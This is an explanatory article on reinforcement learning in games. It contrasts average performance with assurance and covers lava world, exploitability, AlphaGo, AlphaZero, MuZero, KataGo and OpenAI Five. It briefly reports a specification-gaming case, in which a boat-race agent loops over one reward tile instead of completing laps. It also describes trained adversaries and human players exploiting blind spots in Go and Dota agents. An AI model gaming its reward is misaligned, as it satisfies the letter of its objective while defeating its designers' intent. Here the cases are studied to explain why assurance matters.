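# Reinforcement learning in games and robotics: strong average performance and weak assurance

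## What do performance and assurance mean for a reinforcement learning system?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The program tries an action, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts, without being shown the right answers. RL has produced programs that beat champions at board games and video games (AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is the best known), as well as robots that pick up unfamiliar objects, fly racing drones and play table tennis.

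Such results measure performance, meaning how well a system did, usually on average, in the games or trials its builders ran. An engineer deciding whether to let a similar system work near people needs assurance, which means confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that the system stays within stated limits under stated conditions. A system can perform very well with very little assurance, and games small enough to work out by hand show why.

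### A small game with lava

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces a set of miniature games for studying safety problems. In one of them, lava world, a lake of lava and a bridge lie between a start square and a goal square on a small grid. The *agent* is the learning program, which occupies one cell of the grid. The *state* is the current situation, here the grid's layout and the agent's position. The agent's four *actions* are moving left, right, up and down. After each action, the agent receives a *reward*, which is −1 for every step and +50 for reaching the goal. An *episode* is one play of the game from start to finish.

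The *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does, such as "in this cell, go right". A policy can also be random, for example going right nine times in ten. The *return* is the total reward from an episode, so an agent that reaches the goal in ten steps has a return of 50 − 10 = 40.

A *value function* gives, for each state, the return the agent can expect from there on. For a policy that walks straight to the goal, a cell three steps away has the value 47. Values are useful because the immediate reward is −1 almost everywhere, so it does not show whether a step was good. Many RL programs start with guesses for the values and correct them after each move. The program adds the reward it just received to its estimate for the cell it has reached, then shifts its estimate for the cell it left slightly towards that sum. Over many episodes, information about the goal spreads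 backwards from cell to cell.

A table can hold one value for each cell of a ten-by-ten grid, but Go has about 10^170 decision points, too many for any table, according to *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020). Developers instead use a *neural network*, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in a description of the state and outputs a choice of action, an estimate of value, or both. Training adjusts the weights. The network then gives an answer for every state, including those the agent never visited, but the training procedure does not guarantee that those answers are good.

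### What the average is an average over

The usual objective in RL is the expected discounted return:

J(π) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Here π is the policy, R₁ is the reward after the first action, and γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Leike and colleagues set γ to 0.99 for their agents, so the ten-step walk to the goal is worth about 36.1 in training instead of 40. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks with no natural end. In short games it is mostly a convenience for training, and Leike and colleagues left it out of the games themselves.

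The letter E stands for the expectation, a probability-weighted average, and it causes most of the difficulty. The average is over starting states, which come from a distribution that somebody chose. It also covers chance in the environment, such as dice or gusts of wind, and any randomness in the policy. In a game, it depends on what the opponents do, so it is defined only for a particular opponent or mix of opponents. J changes when any of these change, even if the network's weights stay the same.

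In lava world, the agent trains on a single map, and the researchers then test it on a map where the bridge has moved up or down by one cell. A policy that has only memorised a path can be perfect on the first map and still walk into the lava on the second. Leike and colleagues trained two RL algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps on each of their games. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they struggled to reach the maximum in the games that test robustness. Part of the explanation is that the objective can reward staying close to the lava. The agent loses a point for each extra step, so if the shortest safe path on the training map runs along the edge of the lava, a policy that follows the edge scores higher than one that keeps its distance.

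In friend or foe, another of these games, a policy also has no single level of performance until we specify who places the reward. The agent opens one of two boxes, only one of which holds a reward. In the green room, a friend guesses which box the agent will open and puts the reward there. In the red room, a foe makes the same guess and puts the reward in the other box. A policy of always opening the left box collects nearly every reward with the friend and nearly none with the foe.

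Worst-case performance removes the weighting. It is the lowest expected score over every situation or opponent in a stated set S:

W(π) = min over w in S of E[score of π in w]

This measure still averages over chance within each situation w, but a map that turns up once in a million episodes now counts as much as one that turns up every day. The set of situations must be stated, just as the distribution had to be. The worst case over all possible maps is useless because lava surrounds the start on some of them, and no policy can succeed there. A policy could meet a standard based on the worst case over maps whose bridge lies within one cell of its training position.

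### Two policies with a mean of 0.99

Suppose two policies each run 1,000 episodes a day on a task scored from 0 to 1. Policy A scores 0.99 in every episode, while policy B scores 1 in 99% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Both average 0.99, so ranking them by average score produces a tie. Few people would mind if a zero meant a lost board game, but if it meant a robot arm striking somebody, policy B would do this about ten times a day and policy A never would.

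It also matters whether B's failures are random or tied to particular situations. If B has the same 1% chance of failing in every situation, its expected score is 0.99 everywhere, so its worst case, as defined above, equals A's. A and B then differ only in the spread of their individual scores. If B instead always fails from the same 1% of starting positions, its worst case is 0, and its average stays high only while those positions are rare. At a site where they make up half of all episodes, B averages 0.5 while A still averages 0.99. An opponent that can steer play into those positions can make B lose at will.

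A high mean does guarantee something, and a line of arithmetic shows how much. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the mean is m, and a situation makes up a share p of all episodes, then the expected score in that situation is at least

1 − (1 − m)/p

because the total shortfall from a perfect record is 1 − m, and at worst all of it falls in that one situation. With a mean of 0.99, a situation that fills a tenth of the episodes has an expected score of at least 0.9. One that fills a fiftieth has at least 0.5. For a situation that fills a hundredth or less, the bound is zero and the mean guarantees nothing.

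Expected return can account for disasters if the designer penalizes them. If a collision scores −1,000 instead of 0, B's mean drops from 0.99 to −9.01. Adding such a penalty is sensible, but the designer has to think of the failure first, and even a large penalty doesn't change the measured mean if the failure never occurred in the trials.

### Exploitability

Where the situation includes an opponent who wants the agent to lose, game theory offers an exact measure. It applies to two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann first proved in 1928 that such games have what *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, presents as the minimax solution. His proof covered games in which each side makes one choice, and solutions also exist for games of finite length such as chess and Go. Write v(π, σ) for the expected score of policy π against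 an opponent's policy σ. Then

v* = max over π of min over σ of v(π, σ) = min over σ of max over π of v(π, σ)

The number v* is the value of the game, the score that perfect play secures against anybody. *Exploitability* is how far a policy's score against its best possible opponent falls below that:

exploitability(π) = v* − min over σ of v(π, σ)

If a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the value of the game is 0. A player who picks each hand at random with probability one third averages 0 against any opponent, and no policy can guarantee a higher average. A player who always picks rock beats one who always picks scissors but loses every game to one who always picks paper. The worst average score for "always rock" is therefore −1, and its exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1, the maximum. A player who picks rock half the time and the other hands a quarter each also does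 worst against constant paper, losing 1/2 on average from rock and gaining 1/4 from scissors. The average score is −1/4, so the exploitability is 1/4.

| Policy | Against scissors | Against paper | Against a crowd of 99% scissors players and 1% paper players | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 1 | −1 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Half rock, a quarter each of the others | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
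| Each hand a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average against this crowd and the exploitability rank the three policies in opposite orders. "Always rock" is an excellent choice for as long as the crowd stays as it is, and a terrible one as soon as its members notice and switch to paper. (Published figures need some care. *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) adds up the shortfalls of both players, while Timbers and colleagues halve that sum, so a pair of rock players scores 2 by one convention and 1 by the other.)

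Exploitability can fail to distinguish strong programs from weak ones, though. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with a single losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. Exploitability is also very hard to compute, because finding the best possible opponent exactly means going through the whole game tree. This is barely feasible for one simple form of Texas hold'em poker, which has about 10^14 decision points, and infeasible for Go.

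Their alternative is to freeze the policy being tested and train a second agent to beat it. This turns the game into an ordinary RL problem, and the amount of training the attacker needs roughly indicates how well hidden the weakness is. They checked the method in Leduc poker, a miniature game where exploitability can be computed exactly. A trained attacker recovered about 93% of the exploitability of a policy learned with A2C. That policy was slightly more exploitable than random play, at 4.78 against 4.74 (summed over both players). Against a hold'em policy that always calls, however, the attacker recovered only 69% of the known exploitability. So although a successful attack proves that a policy has a weakness, an attack may fail only because the attacker was not good enough.

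### Assurance

Performance, average or worst-case, is a fact about a system, while assurance depends on what people have good reason to believe about it. A policy that was flawless on every map would have perfect performance, but it would have no assurance if nobody could show that it was flawless.

*Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025), the international standard for the field's vocabulary, defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence in a claim. A claim is a true-or-false statement that some exactly defined property stays within limits, for a stated period and under stated conditions. An example is "Over the next 10,000 episodes, on any map whose bridge lies within one cell of its training position, the agent enters the lava at most ten times." "The agent averages 40 points" hardly qualifies, because it states no period or conditions.

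Evidence is the data that bears on the claim, such as results from tests, simulations, inspections and audits, and an argument has to explain why the data supports the claim. Engineers set out the argument and its evidence in a document called a safety case. For lava world, three episodes could provide complete evidence if the bridge can sit in only three places and neither the game nor the policy involves chance. A warehouse robot can't be tested this completely because there is no list of every situation it could face.

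The remaining element is confidence, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) express as a subjective probability in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. An engineer who is 95% confident that the assurance work succeeded estimates a 5% chance that the system still contains faults. In traditional engineering, this confidence comes largely from near-complete understanding of how the critical parts work. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for learned components, because developers arrive at their behaviour by experiment and their inner workings are opaque. Confidence in these components therefore has to depend more on other evidence.

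Assurance requires confidence that a system is dependable. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a dependable system as one that avoids failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. The system's specification has to state both limits for a given environment of use. Assessing an RL system therefore means asking how often it fails, how badly it fails, and under which conditions those answers hold. A mean score blends frequency with severity and is usually reported without the conditions. A Go program that loses one game in a hundred and an autopilot that loses one aircraft in a hundred fail equally often, but the autopilot's failures are far more severe. A tolerable failure rate is meaningful only for a specified kind of failure. For commercial aircraft, Bloomfield and Rushby put the tolerable rate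 of failures that prevent safe flight and landing at about one in a billion hours.

Every guarantee has conditions, even a mathematical proof. The player who picks rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each has an exploitability of zero only if the opponent can't predict the picks. An opponent who has worked out the player's random number generator wins every game, even though the theorem is still true. Bloomfield and Rushby say that finding and stating such assumptions about the environment is often the hardest and most error-prone part of engineering a system.

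A guarantee also refers to a specification, which may be wrong. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a system complies with a specification that did not adequately describe its function. In RL, the reward often serves as the specification. Leike and colleagues illustrate the danger with a boat race in which the agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. The designers want the agent to complete laps, but it can collect as much reward by moving back and forth over one arrow. One could prove that this policy earns at least as much reward as sailing laps, from any starting point, and the proof would be sound even though the boat never completes a lap.

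## How did AlphaGo and its successors learn to win at Go?

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying the last empty point next to it. The game involves no luck or hidden information, so a computer could in principle play perfectly by following every line of play to the end and working backwards from the results.

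Go has far too many lines for this. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, estimate the number as b^d, where b is the number of legal moves in a typical position and d is the length of a game. Chess has b ≈ 35 and d ≈ 80, which gives about 10^124 lines. Go has b ≈ 250 and d ≈ 150, which gives about 10^360. (Many lines lead to the same position, so there are far fewer positions than lines.)

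Chess programs have long looked only some moves ahead and then estimated who is winning from features that experts chose, such as the pieces left on the board and the safety of the king. Such features are harder to find in Go, because all stones are alike and the survival of a group may depend on a fight many moves later. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on RL in games, describes Go as so subtle that no scientist could find rules of thumb that worked. The strongest Go programs before AlphaGo instead estimated who was winning by finishing the game many times with quick, partly random moves and counting the wins, which took them to strong amateur level.

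Google DeepMind's AlphaGo uses neural networks so that it can search fewer positions. A policy network picks out the few moves worth examining, and a value network estimates who will win without playing the game to the end.

### Training the networks

The team first trained a policy network to imitate human players. The network takes in the board and outputs a probability for each legal move. It learned from 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server. On positions outside its training data, its top choice matched the human player's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best previous system. The team also trained a much cruder policy for finishing games quickly. This one matched only 24.2% of human moves, but it took 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

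A network that imitates people learns what they tend to play, whether or not it wins. The second stage therefore used *self-play*, which means training an agent on games against current or past copies of itself. A copy of the imitation network played against randomly chosen earlier versions, with a reward of 0 until the end of the game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Training changed the weights according to the rule

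Δρ ∝ z × ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

Here ρ is the network's weights, p(a|s) is the probability the network gave to the move a it played in position s, and z is the final result. The update makes every move from a won game more likely and every move from a lost game less likely. This also reinforces the winner's blunders, but over many games the losing side blunders more often.

The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations for each move.

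The third stage produced the value network. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, with a squared error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the data held much less information than its size suggested. The team then trained the network on 30 million self-play positions, each from a separate game, and the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

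The value network estimates how the game would end if the improved policy network played both sides. Silver and colleagues use this estimate to approximate the result of perfect play. The approximation is only as good as the policy network's play, because if both copies overlook the same winning reply, the position will look safe from the results of their games.

### Monte Carlo tree search

During a game, AlphaGo combines the networks in *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. Each simulation has four steps.

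1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves through the tree until it reaches the edge.
2. It adds a new position there, and the imitation network assigns each legal move a prior probability.
3. It scores the new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played to the end.
4. It passes the score back along the path, where each move gains one visit and a new average result.

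In the first step, the program chooses between moves with a rule called PUCT. It picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the prior probability the network gives it, N(s,a) is its number of visits, N(s) is the total visits to all moves from the position, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The second term is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high prior probability and few visits.

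Suppose a position has three candidate moves and has been visited 16 times, so √N(s) = 4. Suppose also that c is 1 and results range from 0 (loss) to 1 (win).

| Move | Prior P | Visits | Average result Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.6 × 4/11 = 0.22 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.3 × 4/6 = 0.20 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.20 | 0.60 |

The program explores B next. If that simulation scores 0.25, B's average falls to 0.50 and its bonus shrinks to 0.18, for a total of 0.68, so the following simulation goes to A. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. The number of visits or simulations per move is the usual measure of how much a Go program searches.

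The imitation network supplied better priors than the self-play network, even though the self-play network was stronger. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people choose from a varied set of good moves, whereas RL concentrates on a single best one.

In zero-sum games, this kind of search is guaranteed to converge on the minimax value as the number of simulations grows without limit (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). But a real search stops after a finite number of simulations, and its conclusions depend heavily on which moves the networks led it to explore.

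### The matches with Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, the first time a program had defeated a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. In March 2016 an improved version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in Seoul.

Lee won only game four, after AlphaGo had already secured the match. AlphaGo was ahead by its own estimate when Lee, playing White, wedged a stone between Black's stones in the centre with move 78. According to DeepMind, the policy network had given this move a probability of about one in ten thousand. Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, wrote during the game that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply, move 79. The value network still estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning at around 70% at that point, and the estimate dropped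 sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo then played a run of weak moves and resigned after move 180.

PUCT helps explain how a search can miss such a move. With c set to 1, as in the example, a move with a prior of 0.0001 has a bonus of only 0.03 after 100,000 simulations. The search does not try it as long as some other move scores more than 0.03 above the untried move's starting value. More simulations also don't help much if the value network misjudges the positions that follow. The search averages many evaluations, which tends to cancel scattered errors but not an error that affects a whole family of positions.

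David Silver, who led the research, later called such errors "delusions". He argued that self-play should correct them in time, because a copy of the program that learns to exploit the mistake will start winning. This is plausible, but a copy must first find the moves that exploit it, and the copies have all had much the same training. Self-play left delusions in at least one strong successor, KataGo, which researchers later beat by training opponents to exploit them.

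A later version, AlphaGo Master, beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. That May it defeated Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in Wuzhen, China. Across these games and the matches against Fan and Lee, AlphaGo won 72 games and lost one.

### What the successors removed

AlphaGo Zero did without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started from a network with random weights and gave it only the rules. A single network outputs both the move probabilities p and the value v, and the quick games at the edge of the tree are gone. For every move of self-play, the program runs 1,600 simulations and turns the visit counts into a new set of probabilities, π. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

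(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, z. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those from the search, and the third keeps the weights small (c is a different constant from the one in PUCT). The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so the network learns to suggest, without searching, moves that previously took 1,600 simulations to find. The next round of searches starts from these better predictions.

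After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Some of this gain came from better network design. When the team trained different designs on the same games, switching to a newer type of network and merging the policy and value networks each made a large difference. Comparing AlphaGo Zero with a network of the same design that learned from human moves is a fairer test of the effect of removing human games. The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours.

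AlphaGo Zero also learned Go in a different order from people. Beginners learn early about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training. A program can therefore be strong overall and still lack something every club player knows.

AlphaZero dropped most of the features specific to Go. Earlier programs had used the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its meaning, but AlphaZero did not, because this is not true of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied the same algorithm, with almost the same settings, to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none against the chess program Stockfish, and won 90, drew 2 and lost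 8 against the shogi program Elmo.

AlphaZero beat AlphaGo Zero 60–40 at Go, but its opponent was the version trained for three days, not the much stronger one trained for 40. Over only 100 games, that score is compatible with a true winning rate anywhere from about 50% to 70%.

AlphaZero still needed the rules to work out which position each move in its search would lead to. MuZero, introduced by Schrittwieser and colleagues, uses three learned functions instead. The first turns the board into an internal state, a list of numbers. The second takes a state and a proposed move and produces the next state and any immediate reward. The third predicts the policy and value from a state. Training only requires the predicted reward, policy and value to be accurate, so the internal state need not correspond to an actual board.

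MuZero's rating in Go ended slightly above AlphaZero's, with both using 800 simulations per move. The same method also set a new record for average score across 57 Atari video games. The paper's description of MuZero as playing without knowledge of the rules applies only to its lookahead. The real game still supplied the legal moves in the current position and, at the end, the winner.

### KataGo

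DeepMind did not release these programs for public use, and most research on the weaknesses of Go programs has used KataGo. David Wu, an American computer scientist, developed this open-source program using AlphaZero's method of self-play. A single KataGo network can handle many board sizes and sets of rules. It also predicts the final score and who will own each part of the board, so it learns from more than who won each game.

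Volunteers have supplied the computing power for KataGo's current training run since November 2020. By autumn 2026, according to the project's training site, the program had played more than 106 million training games on 1,520 contributors' machines, and the run had produced 958 networks. Since 2022 KataGo has searched a graph instead of a tree, which lets it reuse its work when different orders of moves lead to the same position.

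The largest recent change is in the type of network. KataGo had used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring patches of the board. A *transformer*, the design behind large language models, can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's first official release with transformer support came out on 29 July 2026, and the developers describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all their predecessors. Self-play began switching to them in late August. In mid-September the developers wrote that training was going well, but the transformers were probably still weaker than they should be because of problems in the training process.

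### What Elo ratings measure

Developers track this kind of progress with Elo ratings, a system that originated in chess. The difference between two players' ratings gives the expected result:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a player with a 200-point lead has about a 76% chance. Ratings show only relative strength, so interpreting one requires including players whose strength is already known. A program's rating also depends on how much it searches. The version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days was rated 5,185 with five seconds per move, but its network was rated only 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching.

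The Elo formula sometimes predicts results very well. AlphaGo Master's rating was 4,858, which was 327 points below AlphaGo Zero's and implies that Zero should win 87% of their games. Zero won 89 out of 100, although both programs had much longer to think than in the games used to calculate the ratings.

However, the formula assumes that one number can describe a player's strength against everybody. If three players always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively, each beats one opponent and loses to the other. All three get the same rating, so the formula predicts an even contest when the result is certain. Such cycles can also arise between Go programs, and KataGo's developers include a variety of networks in their rating games to avoid them.

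Ratings can also rise without a general improvement in play. Suppose a new network differs from its predecessor only in having learned to exploit one mistake, and this is enough to win 76% of their games. Its rating would be 200 points higher, but it would be no stronger against a player who never makes that mistake. Conversely, a weakness that all the networks share doesn't lower their ratings if none of them can exploit it. According to the KataGo site, its ratings may be mildly inflated because its networks play only each other. The site also compares networks at equal visits, which favours large, slow networks because they get more computing time per move.

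### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

Games against people test these programs against opponents from outside their own family. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He chose to start each game with two extra stones on the board, a lead worth about 18 points. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, reports Shin's view that people cannot beat AI in an even game, but that three stones would have given him the advantage.

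Shin also had more time. His limit was five hours, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. He lost the first game, in which an unusual early move by KataGo made a month of preparation useless, but won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) notes that some analysts had thought a six-stone handicap might be necessary. Shin's result with two stones is good evidence against that estimate, at least for a player of his strength who had studied KataGo for months, but it is much weaker evidence that two stones make the contest even. If his chance of winning each game were only 25%, he would win at least two games out of three about 16% of the time. He had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice at this handicap, according to International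 Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, and he said afterwards that he could not be confident of doing so consistently.

The match is also weak evidence about even games, which KataGo would presumably have kept winning. Shin observed that the program doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. This fits how it searches. The search assumes that the opponent will reply about as well as KataGo would, so it rates a gamble that might confuse a tired human as a bad move. A program designed to set traps for people might overcome an 18-point deficit more easily than KataGo.

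Shin started the first game with an estimated chance of winning of about 99%, but he lost. Such estimates come from programs that learned by playing themselves, so they describe what would probably happen if two such programs played on from that position. The true chance was evidently lower with a person playing one side.

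## How well did learned agents play Dota 2 and StarCraft II?

Dota 2 and StarCraft II, two video games with professional leagues, are harder in several ways than Go, where both players see the whole board, take turns, and finish after about 150 moves. In the video games, players see only the parts of the map near their own units, everybody acts at once, and a decision may not pay off for many minutes. OpenAI trained an agent for Dota 2 and DeepMind trained one for StarCraft II, and by the end of 2019 both agents had beaten professional players. OpenAI also let the public play against its agent for four days, which produced an unusually large record of how a very strong RL agent performed against thousands of people trying to find ways to beat it.

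### What Dota 2 adds to Go

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities. Streams of computer-controlled soldiers called creeps walk towards the enemy base. Players collect gold to buy items that make their heroes stronger. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, a building in the other team's base.

In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) describe how they built OpenAI Five, the agent that played the five-a-side game. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, and OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame.

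| | Go | Dota 2, as Five played it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in a game | about 150 | about 20,000 |
| Values describing one situation | about 6,000, all yes-or-no | about 16,000, mostly continuous |
| Actions to choose from | about 250 | 8,000 to 80,000 on average, depending on the hero |
| Hidden from the player | nothing | everything out of sight of the team's units and buildings |

OpenAI Five's network uses the latest observation to assign a probability to each action, and the program draws one action at random according to those probabilities. Unlike AlphaGo, it does not look ahead move by move. Doing so would be very hard in Dota 2, because the program would have to estimate what is in the hidden part of the map and predict the simultaneous actions of nine other heroes.

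Hidden information can also make predictability a weakness. A perfect move in Go stays perfect even if the opponent expects it, but when players act at the same time or can't see each other's preparations, a predictable plan can lose to a counter-plan, just as always playing rock loses to paper.

### Observations and memory

Five read its 16,000 values from the game's programming interface instead of the screen, because drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computation needed. The values include the position and health of each visible unit. The team tried to include only information a human player could find, but Five received all of it at every step, while a person has to move the view and click on things. Berner and colleagues do not think this biases the comparison with people much. Five's average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, compared with about 250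 for people in laboratory tests of visual reactions, and they probably take longer during a Dota game. Some of Five's advantage therefore came from speed and attention rather than strategy.

The network had about 159 million weights, most of them in a *long short-term memory* (LSTM). An LSTM is a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers forward from each step to the next. This lets it use information about things that are no longer visible, such as an enemy hero's last seen position. Five copies of the network with identical weights each controlled one hero, and an extra input identified that hero.

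### Proximal policy optimisation

The team trained the network with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI had introduced in 2017. The network outputs a value estimate alongside the action probabilities. Thousands of machines play games with the current network and send back short segments of play. For each action in a segment, the training program adds up the rewards that followed and the estimated value of the situation at the end of the segment, then subtracts the value the network had predicted before the action. The result is the *advantage*, A. If it is positive, the action turned out better than expected, and training makes that action more likely. In AlphaGo's self-play stage, by contrast, every move in a won game got the same credit, which would be a very weak signal in a game with 20,000 decisions.

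A large update is risky, because the data shows only how the old policy's actions turned out. PPO therefore limits how much a single batch of data can change the policy. Let r be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. Training increases the average of

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" cuts r off at the two limits and ε was 0.2 for Five. Suppose the old policy retreated with probability 10% in some situation and the retreat went better than expected. Raising the probability improves this expression only until it reaches 12%. If the retreat went badly, lowering the probability helps only down to 8%. After that, the program has to collect new games before it can go further.

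Learning speed depended heavily on fresh data. In small-scale experiments, training slowed significantly when the data came from a network only about eight versions behind the current one, a gap of a few minutes in a project of many months. Using each piece of data two or three times instead of once could halve the speed of learning.

Berner and colleagues also had to choose the discount rate γ carefully. They express it as a horizon, H = T / (1 − γ), where T is the 0.133 seconds between decisions. A γ of 0.99, which suits a small gridworld, gives a horizon of about 13 seconds, far too short for a 45-minute game. The team lengthened the horizon from one minute to 14 minutes during training. When they resumed training a skilled agent with different horizons, agents with longer horizons won more often, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes).

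### Rewards and practice opponents

Five received 5 points for winning a game, but that reward came only at the end. The team added smaller rewards for what experienced players consider good, a technique called *reward shaping*. A hero lost 1 point for dying and gained 0.006 for each unit of gold, and destroying an outer tower earned 2.25 for the whole team. The program subtracted the opposing heroes' average reward to keep the game zero-sum. Because heroes become far more powerful as the game goes on, it also reduced every reward except the one for winning by 40% for every ten minutes played.

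Another setting, *team spirit*, determined how much the heroes shared. If a hero earned ρ and the team's average was ρ̄, the hero received

(1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

With τ at 0.3, a hero who earned 1 point while its teammates earned nothing would receive 0.76, and each teammate 0.06. Low values helped at first, when each hero had to learn the basics of fighting, and the researchers later raised τ to 1.

An agent trained only on wins and losses still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, but much more slowly than one trained on the shaped reward. The shaped reward was a useful but imperfect substitute for winning. While debugging, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's numbers to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unaltered version. Berner and colleagues believe training had missed this improvement because the shaped reward was about the same with or without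 the change.

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. An agent that trains only against its latest version can forget how to handle strategies that version never uses. Each old version had a quality score that fell whenever the current agent beat it, so the program increasingly chose old versions that could still win. The team also randomised the line-ups, the items and the heroes' starting strength, hoping to prepare Five for the variety of human play. But every opponent came from the same training run, so Five practised only against strategies that its own versions had found.

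### The scale of training and the limits on the game

OpenAI Five trained from June 2018 to April 2019. In the final stages, updating the network alone took up to 1,536 graphics processors, and each update used nearly 3 million time steps. OpenAI (2019) estimated that Five had played for about 45,000 years. A person who played eight hours a day for ten years would have played for a little over three.

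Restarting after each change to the game or the network would have been too expensive, so the team developed a set of methods, which they called surgery, to transfer the trained weights into a new design without losing skill. They used surgery more than 20 times. Afterwards they trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final version of the game. Training Rerun took two months and about a fifth of the computing power used for Five, and it won over 98% of its games against Five.

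OpenAI Five played only a restricted version of Dota 2. Its developers allowed only 17 of the 117 heroes and removed items that let one player control several units. Hand-written rules determined which items to buy and which abilities to improve, and controlled the courier, a unit that carries purchases to the heroes.

Lifting the limit on heroes may have been harder than short experiments indicated. In those experiments, training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17, and Berner and colleagues suggest that a full run might need about 20% more time. But OpenAI had already spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, and play with the new heroes reached roughly the 95th percentile of players and wasn't improving fast enough to reach professional level before the final match. The short experiments covered only early training, so they can't rule out the same difficulty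 with 80.

### The one-on-one bot of 2017

OpenAI began with a simpler, one-on-one version of Dota 2. In August 2017, OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced a bot that had beaten the world's top professionals at this version. It beat Dendi, a former world champion, on stage at The International, the game's main tournament. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that the bot also beat Arteezy, a top player, 10–0 and Sumail, the best one-on-one player, 6–0, and that Sumail called it unbeatable.

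OpenAI then set up the bot at the tournament and invited visitors to beat it by any means. They played more than 1,000 games and found several ways to win. For instance, a player could lure dozens of creeps into chasing them around the map while the bot's tower slowly crumbled. A player could also buy two items that made their hero faster than the bot's and use the speed to get an early kill. Some strong players killed the bot in the opening by landing several spells in quick succession, which took skill more than trickery. Luring creeps, by contrast, created a situation that the bot had probably never encountered when playing itself.

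The bot's developers already knew how to repair a weakness of this kind once they had seen it. A few days earlier, a professional called Pajkatt had won a game by buying a healing item unusually early, and the developers added that purchase to the bot's training only after he had beaten it.

### From The International to the world champions

In August 2018 the five-a-side agent, OpenAI Five, won its first two games against a team of former professionals and commentators who ranked above 99.95% of players. It lost the third, for which the audience deliberately chose a bad combination of heroes for it. OpenAI (2018) reports that Five's estimated chance of winning that game was 2.9% before play began. Any team might lose with those heroes, so the loss is weak evidence of a flaw in the policy.

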